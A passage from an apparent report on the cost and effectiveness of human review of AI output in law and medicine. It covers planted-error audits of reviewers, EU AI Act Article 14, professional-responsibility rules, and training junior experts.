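| 10% | 60% | 2% | $2,100 |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | $550 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | $50 |
| 2% | 60% | 2% | −$380 |
| 2% | 60% | 0.5% | $355 |

In the first example, the lawyer's review stops being useful once the AI's error rate falls to about 3.2%, or about 4.2% if the review costs $300 per contract. The assumption that reviewers overturn only 2% of right answers may be too optimistic, since the doctors who used CORA overturned about 10%.

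The calculation assumes that wrongly overturning a correct answer costs as much as missing an error, but a firm can change that. Suppose the lawyer can't replace the AI's rating but can send the contract to a colleague, who settles the question correctly for $1,000. With an AI error rate of 2%, the lawyer would send on about 32 of the 1,000 contracts, and the review would be worth about $570 per contract instead of losing $380. Real colleagues make mistakes, but the example shows that letting reviewers consult a colleague can be worth more than letting them overrule the AI.

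### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Few firms know any of these numbers, but a firm can measure two of them by planting errors. It takes finished cases that several experts have verified, inserts mistakes into some, and mixes them all into the reviewer's normal queue. The share of planted errors that the reviewer reports estimates c, and the share of untouched cases that they wrongly change estimates o. The firm then has to make sure no planted error reaches a client.

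The firm needs enough cases to estimate both rates. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, the true share is probably between 46% and 74%. In the first example, the review is useful if reviewers catch more than 38%, so 50 planted errors would be enough. If they wrongly change 4 of 200 untouched cases, the true share could be from about 0.5% to 5%. The review becomes harmful at just over 3%, so the firm would need around 2,000 untouched cases to be reasonably sure the true share is lower. Audits that only count missed errors leave out wrong changes, which are harder to measure and matter more when the AI is usually right.

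Airports have long tested their screeners in this way, by projecting images of weapons and other prohibited items onto X-rays of real luggage. Real threats are so rare that screeners would otherwise get almost no feedback, and people are more likely to miss things they seldom see. Lawyers and doctors who check a model's work will probably face the same problems as its mistakes become rarer, so planted errors may help to keep them alert as well as measure their performance. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, which reports two studies of such tests, recommends pooling results and using a large, representative collection of images. A dozen planted clauses would therefore be too few for a law firm to rank its lawyers.

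*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that the method measures only how well people find the kinds of errors that somebody thought to plant. Its examples include a sign error, an unsuitable statistical test, and test data that leaked into the training set. A reviewer could find all of these and still miss a new kind of mistake. The paper also recommends repeating the measurement, because reviewers may lose their ability to check even if they do as many checks as before.

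AI can do some of the checking. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial tools review them. The best system found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of adding a mistake. GUIDE also missed omissions, so experts with limited time may do well to focus on finding them. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and using all the tools together could also raise hundreds of unfounded objections.

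How reviewers check the work also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a study in which 36 people supervised a programming agent. They felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran general checks instead of tests designed to expose faults in that particular program. Planting errors in the work and showing reviewers which ones they missed would at least correct their overconfidence.

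### Rules that require a human

Some laws require human oversight whether or not it is worthwhile. The most important is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers systems the law classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

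These rules don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment passed in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A law firm's contract-review tool, such as LEXI, probably falls into neither category.

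Lawyers and doctors remain professionally responsible for the work they do with AI. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, requires lawyers to check AI output, with the amount of checking depending on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts need not read them all if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate. This is close to the audit described above, except that it tests the tool rather than the reviewer. The US Federation of State Medical Boards took a similar position in 2024, holding doctors who choose to use AI responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. Doctors should be able to explain why they followed or rejected a recommendation.

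*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that these policies can do harm. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidelines on government use of algorithms, for example in courts and welfare offices, and compared what they expect of people with research on how people use algorithms. Most of the research suggests that people can't reliably do what the policies require. The policies therefore create "a false sense of security", which makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty system. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who had the final say.

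Green argues that a government agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval. Green doesn't want governments to drop human involvement and leave decisions to algorithms.

Evidence since 2021 supports much of Green's argument. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. The researchers attributed 45.5% of the errors clinicians made with AI to automation bias. But Green's evidence mostly predates large language models, and MASAI's results show that a workflow with a human in it can work well. MASAI's Swedish researchers tested the whole workflow on real patients before recommending it, which is roughly what Green wants agencies to do.

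Article 14 is stronger than policies that only require a person to make the final decision, because the person must be able to overrule the system. But it sets no minimum for how many errors that person should catch, so a hospital could train its staff, give them a stop button and never find out whether they notice mistakes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls arrangements that only look like control "fictional human oversight". It suggests checking how often reviewers overrule the system, how good those decisions are, and whether they could have changed the outcome. Article 14's word "effectively" might allow regulators to ask for such evidence, but this will depend on standards that are overdue.

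### Training the next experts

All these designs need experts, but most reduce the routine work through which people used to become experts. *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model*, an opinion article from the American think tank Brookings, suggests copying how hospitals train doctors. Residents examine patients and propose treatments from the start, while senior doctors supervise them, discuss their decisions and gradually give them more freedom. Junior lawyers would observe negotiations, practise courtroom arguments and slowly take over cases, instead of spending years reviewing documents.

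Residents are useful to hospitals, however, because someone has to examine the patients, while a law firm can negotiate without a trainee in the room. US residency also relies on public money from Medicare, which pays hospitals for part of the training. The article proposes that firms automating junior roles pay into a fund for such programmes. This could help where trained lawyers don't produce enough more than a beginner using AI for the firm to recover the cost of training them.

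Britain's apprenticeship levy, which the article offers as a model, has had mixed results. Large employers pay a tax that they can recover only by spending it on approved training. In the year after the levy began in 2017, about a quarter fewer people started apprenticeships in England, and some employers used the money to train managers they already had. A fund for junior lawyers would need rules to prevent this.

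Nobody appears to have tested a residency programme of this kind in an office profession. A large firm could do so by starting the programme in randomly chosen offices. After two years, it could give all its trainees the same contracts with planted errors and check whether those in the programme find more of the errors without AI than the other trainees do.

The evidence is a little better for regular practice without AI, which *Builder, Defender, Breaker* includes among its conditions for competent review. Shen and Tamkin's results support it for people learning something new, though their trial lasted little more than an hour. For experts, the evidence comes from the disputed colonoscopy study and research with pilots. If lawyers, like pilots, lose diagnostic skills before manual ones, an afternoon spent looking for errors in contracts without AI would help them more than one spent drafting.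 Researchers still have to test whether a few hours a month are enough, or help at all.

Planted errors could also serve as training, because they provide the quick, clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. A trainee could review 40 contracts and learn the same day which dangerous clauses they had missed. However, the exercise could only include clauses that an expert already knew to be dangerous.

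Most firms are making decisions about junior staff without such evidence. The blog scndordereffects reports in *The Apprenticeship Trap* that PwC cut about 200 entry-level jobs in the UK and cited AI as a reason. It also cites a survey in which 86% of large law firms planned to employ more associates by 2027, but only 35% planned to take on more first-year lawyers. The other firms aren't necessarily cutting their intake. But firms that want more associates without training more beginners have to keep people longer or recruit them from competitors, and they can't all gain associates from each other at once.

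Frank Nagle, an economist at MIT, calls cutting junior staff a "critical strategic mistake" in Entrepreneur's *AI Is Letting Companies Cut Entry-Level Jobs*. IBM seems to agree. In February 2026 it announced that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States that year, including for jobs that AI can supposedly do. It had rewritten the job descriptions so that junior programmers would spend less time on routine code and more with customers. IBM didn't say how many people it would hire, and it will take years to see whether programmers who start this way can later tell good code from bad.
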